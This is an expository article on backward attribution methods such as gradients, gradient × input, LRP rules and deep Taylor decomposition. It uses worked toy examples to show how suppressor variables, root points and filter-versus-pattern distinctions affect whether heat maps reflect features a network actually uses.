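# Whether backward attribution methods highlight features a neural network actually uses

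## How scores are passed backward through a network

A backward attribution method is a procedure for explaining one output of a neural network. It uses a formula to pass a score back from the output through the network's layers until each input feature (a pixel, a word, a measurement) has a share of the score. For an image, the shares form a heat map, in which each pixel's colour shows the size of its share. Someone who sees a bright patch over a cat's ears may conclude that the network recognised the cat by its ears.

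The bright patches in a heatmap may not mark the features the network used, and attribution methods often disagree about where those patches belong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Attribution scores are now also used to correct spurious behaviour in vision models and to find the components of a language model that carry out a given task (*Playing the Network Backward*, 2026), so an error in the scores can do more damage than a misleading picture would.

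### The forward pass

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a list of units. Every unit holds one number, its activation. Write $a_i$ for the activation of unit $i$ in one layer and $w_{ij}$ for the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above. Then

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

The constant $b_j$ is the bias. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small group. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

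A classifier's last layer has one unit per class. Each unit's value is the score, or logit, for its class, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Backward methods usually start from the logit. A probability flattens out as it approaches one, and *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that attribution scores computed from it shrink when several features supply the same evidence.

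A network small enough to work by hand is useful for comparing the methods. It has two inputs, $x = (1, 2)$, two hidden units and no biases:

- $h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 3$
- $h_2 = 2x_1 - 0.5x_2 = 1$
- output $= h_1 - h_2 = 2$

Both hidden units are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises $h_1$ by 0.1 and $h_2$ by 0.2, so the output falls by 0.1. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 instead raises $h_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $h_2$ by 0.05, so the output rises by 0.15. Dividing each change in the output by 0.1 gives the gradient of the output with respect to the input, $(-1, 1.5)$.

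### The backward pass as a chain of matrices

Software computes the gradient from the top down, one layer at a time, and each step is a multiplication by a matrix. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the other backward methods in the same form. If $r^{(n)}$ is a vector of scores at the output, with zeros everywhere except at the class to explain, the scores at the input are

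$$r^{(0)} = C_1 C_2 \cdots C_n \, r^{(n)}.$$

Each matrix $C_l$ has one row for every unit in the lower layer and one column for every unit in the upper layer. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the factor by which unit $j$'s score passes down to unit $i$. For the gradient that factor is the weight $w_{ij}$ if unit $j$ is active and zero if the ReLU has switched it off, and the starting score is 1. In the small network this gives

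$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 1 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} \cdot 1=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Apart from the choice of starting score, most of the methods differ from the gradient only in the entries of these matrices. The entries usually depend on the activations, so each input has its own chain of matrices. Guided backpropagation does not quite fit this description because it sets negative scores to zero as it passes them backward, which is not multiplication by a fixed matrix.

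A common variant, gradient × input, leaves the backward pass unchanged and multiplies each entry of the resulting gradient by its feature's value, which here gives $(1 \cdot -1,\ 2 \cdot 1.5) = (-1, 3)$. Shrikumar and colleagues note that each product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if that feature were zero.

### The LRP rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is a family of rules for filling in the matrices. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it with one central requirement. The score, which they call relevance, starts at the output as the value $f(x)$, and its total should stay the same from layer to layer:

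$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(0)}.$$

This property, called conservation, holds whenever every column of each matrix sums to one, because each unit then passes back exactly as much score as it received.

The simplest way to get such columns is to divide a unit's relevance in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to it. The contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the **z-rule** (also known as LRP-0) uses the factor

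$$C_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}.$$

Biases make conservation approximate. If $z_j$ includes a bias, the bias receives a fraction $b_j / z_j$ of unit $j$'s score, and the units below receive the rest.

Large contributions of opposite sign cause a worse problem. Suppose a unit receives 10 from one input and −9.9 from another. Its total is 0.1, and the z-rule multiplies its relevance by 100 for one input and by −99 for the other. The **ε-rule** adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of $z_j$:

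$$C_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the factors in the example shrink to 50 and −49.5. They now sum to 0.5, so the stabilizer has absorbed half of the relevance. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all of it.

Other rules tame the cancellation by favouring positive contributions. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$, the **γ-rule**, in the form that *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives, is

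$$C_{ij} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}.$$

At γ = 0 this is the z-rule, and as γ grows, negative weights matter less. The formula assumes non-negative activations. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a longer version that treats negative activations symmetrically.

The **αβ-rule** separates the two signs altogether. Write $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ for the positive and negative parts of the contribution. Then

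$$C_{ij} = \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0.$$

The original paper has a plus sign between the terms, with the condition α + β = 1. The two forms become the same when β changes sign, so the popular setting α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1 in the older notation.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves only the positive contributions, and this is the **z⁺-rule**:

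$$C_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}.$$

The same rule is also called Excitation Backprop. All of these rules are still in use. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), for instance, compares the ε-, z⁺-, γ- and αβ-rules on one fixed model, starting each from the class logit.

### The same network under each rule

Under the z-rule the output's relevance of 2 divides between the hidden units in proportion to their contributions, 3 and −1, so $h_1$ receives 3 and $h_2$ receives −1. The 3 at $h_1$ splits into 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. The contributions to $h_2$ are 2 and −1, and they turn its relevance of −1 into −2 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$. Adding up gives $(-1, 3)$. As matrices:

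$$\begin{pmatrix}1/3 & 2\\ 2/3 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3/2\\ -1/2\end{pmatrix}\cdot 2=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The z⁺-rule drops the negative contribution of $h_2$ at the very first step. All the relevance goes to $h_1$, which divides it one to two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/3 & 1\\ 2/3 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\cdot 2\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.67\\ 1.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

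The same arithmetic with the other rules gives the following scores.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| z-rule | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | −1.33 | 7.33 | 6 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

The z⁺-rule credits $x_1$ with a third of the output, although raising $x_1$ lowers the output. This happens because the rule follows only the path through $h_1$, where $x_1$ pushes the output up, and ignores the path through $h_2$, where $x_1$ pushes it down harder. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) states that positive heat maps assume the model contains no contradictory evidence, an assumption this network violates.

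The γ-rule sits between the two. It gives $x_1$ a negative score when γ is below 0.5, zero at 0.5, and a positive score above it. Practitioners usually set γ above zero to make heat maps more robust, and in this network the value they choose also determines whether $x_1$ appears to support or oppose the output.

The total of 6 for the αβ-rule looks like a mistake but follows from the formula. The condition α − β = 1 preserves the total only at units that receive contributions of both signs. Unit $h_1$ receives none that are negative, so the β term has nothing to subtract, and α doubles the relevance passing through. (This assumes that the software treats the empty negative term as zero, as it will if it adds a small stabilizer to each denominator.)

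### Why the z-rule is gradient × input

The z-rule and gradient × input give the same scores in the table and in every network built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, as long as biases are counted as contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) proves it by working down the network one layer at a time.

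The reason is a cancellation. Take a unit $i$, an active unit $j$ above it, and an output $k$ above that. The relevance passing from $k$ to $i$ through $j$ picks up two factors:

$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} = \frac{a_i w_{ij} w_{jk}}{a_k}.$$

The activation $a_j$ cancels, as does $a_k$, because it is the starting relevance. Summing over all active units $j$ leaves $a_i \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk}$, where the sum is the gradient. The same argument applies to any number of layers. An inactive ReLU has zero activation, so it contributes nothing and receives no relevance, and the gradient through it is also zero. A max-pooling layer passes both the gradient and the relevance only to the unit with the largest activation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the successor to the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, states the result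 as equality up to a scaling factor when no numerical stabilizers are used.

With the stabilizer in place, the ε-rule departs from gradient × input because each unit passes down only a fraction $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of what it would pass under the z-rule. In the small network with ε = 1, $h_1$ passes three quarters and $h_2$ only half, so the unit with the smaller $|z_j|$ loses a larger share of its score.

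The identity with gradient × input is an argument for the z-rule. For any one input, a ReLU network computes the same result as some linear function, and the z-rule splits that function exactly into its terms. But the rule also shares the weaknesses of gradient × input, two of which are easy to see.

Rules that multiply by the input, such as the z-rule, always give a feature with value zero a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on a black background whose pixels have value zero. The z-rule put nearly all its relevance on the strokes of the digit. The plain gradient also marked the gap at the top of a handwritten 4, where extra ink would turn the digit into a 9. When the experimenters added random noise to the images, the background was no longer zero and the z-rule's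 heat maps lost their crispness, some of which had come from multiplying by the input.

The other problem is saturation. Consider $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The output is 1, the ReLU is inactive, and the gradient is zero, so gradient × input and the z-rule both assign $x$ a score of zero. Yet setting $x$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to handle this case. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a chosen reference input, and passes these differences backward instead of the gradient.

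### Root points

A contribution is always measured relative to some reference point. Gradient × input implicitly compares the input with zero. Montavon and colleagues made the comparison explicit in a framework called deep Taylor decomposition and derived several propagation rules from it.

One neuron is enough to see how. Let the weights be $w = (2, -1)$ and the input $x = (3, 2)$, so that the output is $6 - 2 = 4$. A root point is a reference input $\tilde{x}$ at which the output is zero. Given one, the score of each input is its weight times its distance from the root:

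$$R_i = w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

The scores sum to $w \cdot x - w \cdot \tilde{x} = 4 - 0$, so they conserve the output. But this neuron has infinitely many roots, since every point $(t, 2t)$ is one, and four of them reproduce rules from the literature.

| Root point | How to reach it from $x = (3, 2)$ | Scores | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | shrink both inputs to zero | (6, −2) | z-rule |
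| (0.6, 1.2) | shrink both, $x_1$ twice as fast | (4.8, −0.8) | γ-rule, γ = 1 |
| (1, 2) | shrink only inputs with positive weight | (4, 0) | z⁺-rule |
| (1.4, 2.8) | go to the nearest root | (3.2, 0.8) | w²-rule |

The w²-rule is new here. The line to the nearest root runs along the weight vector, so the shares are proportional to the squared weights, 4 to 1 in this example. The input's values affect only the amount to be shared.

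Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, put the derivation into a single formula. Choose a direction $v$, walk from $x$ along it until the neuron's output reaches zero, and the neuron's relevance $R$ divides as

$$R_i = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'} v_{i'}} R.$$

Setting $v = x$ gives the z-rule, and setting $v = w$ gives the w²-rule. For the z⁺-rule, $v$ equals $x$ at the inputs with positive weights and zero elsewhere. The origin doesn't quite fit this family, because a neuron with a bias does not necessarily output zero there.

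All four pairs of scores sum to 4, so conservation doesn't distinguish between them. In fact, any scores $R_i$ that sum to 4 come from a root point, given by $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - R_i / w_i$. For a single neuron with no zero weights, then, scores conserve the output if and only if they come from a root point.

The inventors of these methods knew that conservation was a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues gave the example of dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which conserves the total but gives every input a score with the same sign as the output. On this neuron, that gives (3, 1). Montavon and colleagues mention two cruder schemes, one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that assigns everything to the first pixel. Both conserve the total and are positive. Here they give (2, 2) and (4, 0), and the z⁺-rule also gives (4, 0).

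Choosing the root requires a criterion besides conservation. Montavon and colleagues suggest that a good reference for a picture of a building should be the same picture with the building blurred away and the trees and sky untouched. In practice, they choose the root based on the range of values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any real number, they take the nearest root, which leads to the w²-rule. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so for these they search along a segment that stays non-negative, which leads to the z⁺-rule. For pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum value, they derive another variant that accounts for both bounds.

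These criteria still leave many possible roots. In the example, every root with $t \ge 0$ is non-negative, and there are infinitely many of those. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose one, and they extend this criticism to the whole framework when it is applied through many layers. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a root is an input to which the neuron does not respond. It therefore treats choosing a root as estimating the distractor, the part of the input that the weights cancel. Subtracting the distractor from the input leaves an estimate of the signal, the part that varies with the output. On this view, the right root depends on the data as well as the weights.

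Practitioners often mix the rules. Sixt and Landgraf describe a popular combination that applies the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers of an image network (the lower layers, which scan for local patterns) and the z-rule in the fully connected layers near the output.

### Two senses of use

The disagreement over $x_1$ in the small network is partly about what it means for a network to use a feature. A network makes *functional use* of a feature if changing the feature changes the output, and *informational use* if the feature carries information about what the output represents. This contrast comes from the 2017 paper by Kindermans and colleagues, which separates the function that a network applies to its input from the signal that the function extracts.

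A feature can have functional use without informational use, or the reverse. Suppose a model estimates how loudly someone is speaking by subtracting a recording of only the room's hum from a recording made near the speaker. Changing the hum recording changes the estimate, so its use is functional, but on its own that recording carries no information about the speaker. A third recording, also made near the speaker, would carry plenty of information even if the model gave it a weight of zero. We can check functional use from the network alone by changing an input and watching the output, but to check informational use we also need to know how the features vary together in the data.

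Researchers commonly check heat maps with two tests. The randomization test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, often starting from the last layer, and checks whether the heat map changes. The deletion test removes the features with the highest scores and checks whether this changes the output more than removing other features does.

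## A linear model whose weights point away from the signal

The same problem as in the hum recording arises in brain research. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on many measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes, and take a large weight as a sign that a channel picks up the brain activity they are studying. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed with a two-channel example that this can be wrong. One channel records the brain activity plus a strong heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to remove the heartbeat, so both channels get weights of the same size, although only the first contains any brain activity.

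Kindermans and colleagues used this example to test backward attribution methods. They generate each input as

$$x = y\,(1, 0) + \varepsilon\,(1, 1),$$

where $y$ is the target, a number between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that is independent of it. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the stabilizer in the ε-rule.) So $x_1 = y + \varepsilon$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon$. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ give $x_1 - x_2 = y$, and the model makes no errors. A linear model is the simplest neural network, and Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation method should work reliably here before anyone applies it to a network with millions of weights.

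The data vary with $y$ along the signal direction, $(1, 0)$, and with the noise along the distractor direction, $(1, 1)$. The weight vector is perpendicular to the distractor and 45 degrees away from the signal. Input $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, meaning it has no statistical association with $y$ but improves the prediction because the model can subtract it from $x_1$.

### Why the noise sets the direction of the weights

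The weights must cancel the distractor, so $w \cdot (1, 1) = 0$, and recover the signal at the right size, so $w \cdot (1, 0) = 1$. The first condition alone restricts $w$ to multiples of $(1, -1)$, and the second sets the multiple to 1.

We can see this by changing each direction in turn. If the signal direction changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, the weights stay at $(1, -1)$, because $2 - 1 = 1$. If it changes to $(0, 1)$, the weights flip sign but stay on the same line. If the signal direction is $(1, 0)$ again and the distractor changes to $(2, 1)$, the weights become $(1, -2)$. The weight on $x_2$ is then twice as large in magnitude as the weight on $x_1$, even though $x_2$ still contains no signal. With more than two inputs, a single distractor doesn't fully determine the line the weights lie on, but each additional distractor constrains it further.

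Real noise rarely cancels exactly, and Haufe and colleagues give a second example in which it doesn't. Two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in $x_1$ and identical means in $x_2$, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for $x_1$, 0.04 for $x_2$, and 0.92 for the best weighted sum of the two, whose weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$. The larger weight is on $x_2$, and this time it is positive, so neither its size nor its sign shows that $x_2$ is uninformative.

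Weights and signal do line up when the noise has no structure. Suppose the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and no correlations. Then no choice of weights can cancel it, and least-squares regression gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{var}(y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)\,\lVert a \rVert^2 + \sigma^2}\; a,$$

where $a$ is the signal direction. More noise shrinks the weights without turning them. Kindermans and colleagues think that trained image networks mostly face structured distractors, since cancelling a distractor is how a layer becomes invariant to it.

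### The scores on two samples

Two samples can have the same target, $y = 1$, but different noise. With $\varepsilon = 2$ the input is $(3, 2)$, and with $\varepsilon = -2$ it is $(-1, -2)$. The model outputs 1 both times. Since only $x_1$ contains the signal, a map of the signal should be $(1, 0)$ for both.

| Method | Scores at (3, 2) | Root point | Scores at (−1, −2) | Root point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
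| Gradient | (1, −1) | none | (1, −1) | none |
| Gradient × input, z-rule | (3, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| w²-rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The z⁺-rule does worst in one respect, because it gives the whole score to $x_1$ in one sample and to $x_2$ in the other, although only the noise differs. Someone who looked only at samples with positive noise would think the rule worked perfectly.

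Gradient × input splits into a part from the signal and a part from the distractor:

$$w \odot x = (y, 0) + (\varepsilon, -\varepsilon),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The forward pass adds up the two entries, so the noise cancels. The backward pass keeps them separate, so it doesn't. Kindermans and colleagues blame these leftover terms for the noisy look of z-rule heat maps. If the noise averages zero, then averaging the signed scores over many samples with $y = 1$ does give $(1, 0)$. Averaging their absolute values does not.

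The root points explain the rest of the table. On this model every root has the form $(t, t)$, because the output is zero when the inputs are equal. Measured from that root, the scores are

$$(y + \varepsilon - t,\; t - \varepsilon).$$

The score of $x_2$ is therefore the gap between $t$ and the noise, which is zero only when the root point equals the distractor. The z-rule sets $t$ to 0. The w²-rule sets $t$ to the mean of the two inputs, which always differs from the noise by $y/2$. The z⁺-rule's root point equals the distractor exactly when $y$ and $\varepsilon$ are both positive. None of these rules uses information about how the inputs vary together.

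### Filter and pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a *filter*, because it extracts the output from the data. They contrast it with the *pattern*, the direction in the data along which the output varies. To find the pattern $a$ for an output $\hat{y}$, write the input as $x = a\hat{y} + \text{noise}$ (with all means set to zero) and require the noise to be uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat{y}$ gives

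$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, \hat{y})}{\mathrm{var}(\hat{y})}.$$

In the example, $x_1$ has covariance $\mathrm{var}(y)$ with the output and $x_2$ has covariance zero, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$ for every sample. For a linear model, the covariance $\mathrm{cov}(x, \hat{y})$ equals $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The filter and the pattern therefore point the same way only if multiplying $w$ by $\Sigma_x$ leaves its direction unchanged, as happens when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

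To see how much this matters with more channels, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise, and the signal and distractor overlapped in one corner. They fitted logistic regressions to 100 such datasets and compared the weights with the true signal pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for plain logistic regression, 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and 0.76 with a penalty on large weights. Converting the weights to patterns raised all the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. In the example run they show, every filter also had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. Making the weights sparse did not remove this problem, although sparse models are often said to be easier to interpret.

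A pattern locates the signal less reliably when the model's output is less accurate. If training had stopped at $w = (1, -0.5)$, the output would be $y + 0.5\varepsilon$, which covaries with $x_2$, so the pattern would highlight $x_2$ too. That pattern would fairly describe this worse model, whose output does contain noise, but it would mislead someone looking for the signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

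### An input that the model ignores

The pattern has the opposite weakness to the gradient, because it can highlight an input the model doesn't use. Suppose we add a third input that is an exact copy of the target, $x_3 = y$, and give it a weight of zero. The model still outputs $x_1 - x_2$, and $x_3$ has no effect on the output. But $x_3$ covaries perfectly with the output, so the pattern is now $(1, 0, 1)$.

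The pattern depends on the model only through its outputs. Another model that copied $x_3$ and ignored the other two inputs would produce the same outputs on these data, so its pattern would also be $(1, 0, 1)$. A reader could not tell the two models apart from the pattern alone.

Multiplying each weight by its pattern entry solves both problems and gives $(1, 0, 0)$. The suppressor gets zero because its pattern entry is zero, and the ignored copy gets zero because its weight is zero. These products always sum to 1, since $w \cdot \mathrm{cov}(x, \hat{y})$ is the variance of the output, so they divide the whole output among the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues obtain the same scores by taking the estimated distractor as the root point, a method they call PatternAttribution and extend to deep networks. An input gets a nonzero score only if it has both functional and informational use. This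 standard is stricter than either sense alone, and it excludes the suppressor, $x_2$, even though the model would fail without it.

### Other methods on the same problem

Methods other than the backward rules also give suppressors a score. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI is explainable artificial intelligence), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores of about a dozen popular methods by hand. Their problem has two equally likely classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The informative feature is $x_1 = y + \eta_1$ and the suppressor is $x_2 = \eta_2$. The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$.

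The best estimate of $\eta_1$ from $x_2$ is $(c s_1 / s_2)\, x_2$, and the optimal classifier subtracts it:

$$w \propto \left(1,\; -\frac{c s_1}{s_2}\right).$$

In one illustration, Wilming and colleagues use $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$. The weights, scaled to unit length, are then about $(0.70, -0.71)$. A classifier with only $x_1$ would be right 87% of the time on these data. Adding the suppressor raises this to 97%.

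The table gives the suppressor's score for these values and includes two kinds of Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. The marginal version fills in the unknown features from their overall distribution, while the conditional version uses their distribution given the features already known.

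| Method | What it measures | Score of the suppressor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | change in output per unit of the feature | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | gradient times distance from a baseline | −0.71 × distance |
| Deletion | rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 0.25 |
| Permutation | rise in squared error when the feature is shuffled across samples | 0.51 |
| Marginal Shapley value | see above | −0.71 × $x_2$ |
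| Conditional Shapley value | see above | −0.36 × ($x_2$ − its expected value given $x_1$) |
| Pattern | covariance with the output | 0 |
| FIRM | how far the average output varies with the feature's value | 0 |
| Weight × pattern | product of the two | 0 |

LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near one input, recovers the model's weights and so also gives the suppressor a nonzero score. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision, and here that change always involves $x_2$. LRP's scores depend on the root point. With the distractor as the root, LRP reduces to weight × pattern and gives the suppressor a score of zero.

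Researchers use deletion and permutation to check other methods. A heat map that highlights the suppressor will score well in a deletion test, because removing $x_2$ hurts the classifier, while one that omits it can score worse. Relying on the test therefore means accepting one side of the dispute over what counts as use, namely that a model uses a feature if removing it hurts performance.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to those methods' use of the statistics of the training data. Some such information is necessary. If the first input were $y$ plus independent noise and the second were $-y$ plus independent noise of its own, the best weights would again be proportional to $(1, -1)$, but both inputs would be informative. A method that had only the weights and one example couldn't distinguish this case from the original. But using the data doesn't guarantee a zero. The conditional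 Shapley value uses the full joint distribution and still gives the suppressor a nonzero score, because $x_2$ changes the expected output once $x_1$ is known.

### Whether the suppressor's score is a mistake

Wilming and colleagues treat the non-zero scores as errors. They tentatively propose that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this the statistical association property and defend it as a necessary but not sufficient condition. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the pattern idea to non-linear models, and the term "false-positive" in its title reflects the same view.

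Haufe and colleagues (2026) base their argument on how people use attribution scores to diagnose models and data, make scientific discoveries, and decide what to change in the world. They argue that in each case, people assume a feature with a high score is related to the target. One of their examples is a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts for age, and a method that scores age highly could lead a doctor to think that age is a risk factor.

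The same paper questions whether the model "uses" a suppressor at all. In the two-channel example, a stronger heartbeat raises both channels equally, and the weight on $x_2$ keeps the output unchanged.

The best reply comes from a debate about Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish between a feature of an object in the world and the number given to the algorithm. The two are usually equal, but one can imagine changing the number alone. These numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. In the example, the output depends on the number in $x_2$, not on the heartbeat. If $x_1$ stays at 3 and $x_2$ falls from 2 to 1, the output rises from 1 to 2, so a method that gives $x_2$ a non-zero score describes the model correctly.

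Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal over conditional Shapley values, and their main example is a function that ignores one of two identical inputs. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. When both are 1, the conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ is 1/4, while the marginal value is 0. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict mortality without body mass index as an input, but the conditional values still credited body mass index because it correlates with the model's inputs. They conclude that an explanation should be true to the model when the goal is to explain the model itself, which they think is the goal in most applications.

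A serious objection to changing one number alone is that it can produce inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management for this reason. In the two-input example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ never differ by more than 1, because $y$ lies between −1 and 1. Gradient × input gives $x_2$ a score of −2 at $(3, 2)$ by comparing that input with $(3, 0)$, where the model would output 3. The arithmetic is right, but the data-generating process cannot produce $(3, 0)$.

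The association requirement has its own problem with features that interact. Suppose $y = 1$ if exactly one of two independent fair coin flips comes up heads. The two flips together determine $y$, but neither alone is associated with it. Under the statistical association property, a method could not call either flip important. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use this case, known as XOR, to separate two statistical notions of irrelevance. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough, and Haufe is also the lead author of the paper that defends the requirement.

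A feature could instead count as relevant if it adds information once all the others are known. Both coin flips are then relevant, and so is the suppressor, because given $x_1 = 3$, learning that $x_2 = 2$ reveals that $y = 1$. But this definition fails if the data also contain the copy $x_3 = y$. Any two of the three inputs then determine $y$, so each one adds nothing to the other two, and all three count as irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that these are different questions, not competing estimates of one quantity. Judging by these small examples, they are right, and whether a suppressor's score is a false positive depends on what someone wants to use the score for.

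### What each answer is good for

Janzing and colleagues clearly have the better argument when the goal is to find out what would break a model. If the sensor behind $x_2$ fails and reads zero, the output changes from $y$ to $y + \varepsilon$. An engineer needs to know that the model relies on that sensor, and the pattern, or weight × pattern, would hide it. Haufe and colleagues accept a version of this point in their 2026 paper, where they say that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model actually uses.

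Debugging often means the narrower task of checking whether a model relies on a misleading clue. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so networks could use it as a shortcut. In another, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class. Scores were on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Models trained on the first dataset scored 0.92 on new images of the same kind, but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Models trained on the second scored 0.89 on both kinds of image.

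Five attribution methods, including two LRP rules, highlighted the watermark in both groups of models. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training accounted for at most 3% of the variation in how much importance it received, while its presence in the test image accounted for more than 45%. So a highlighted watermark was almost no evidence of a shortcut. This supports the warning from Haufe's group, but suppression can't be the whole explanation, because the methods also highlighted the watermark in models that had never seen one during training. Clark and colleagues think the methods respond mostly to sharp, conspicuous structure in the image.

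Suppose an auditor is checking the model $x_1 - x_2$ for discrimination, where $x_1$ is a test score that depends partly on ability and partly on an applicant's group, and $x_2$ records the group effect. The model removes the group effect by subtracting $x_2$. If the auditor saw a large attribution score on $x_2$ and deleted it, the model would be left with $x_1$ alone, and its output would vary with group. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness differ in this way. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute, and the model with $x_2$ satisfies it. A criterion that requires the output to stay the same when only the attribute changes is satisfied only after the deletion. The attribution score on $x_2$ is accurate, but it doesn't show whether $x_2$ makes the output depend on group or removes that dependence.

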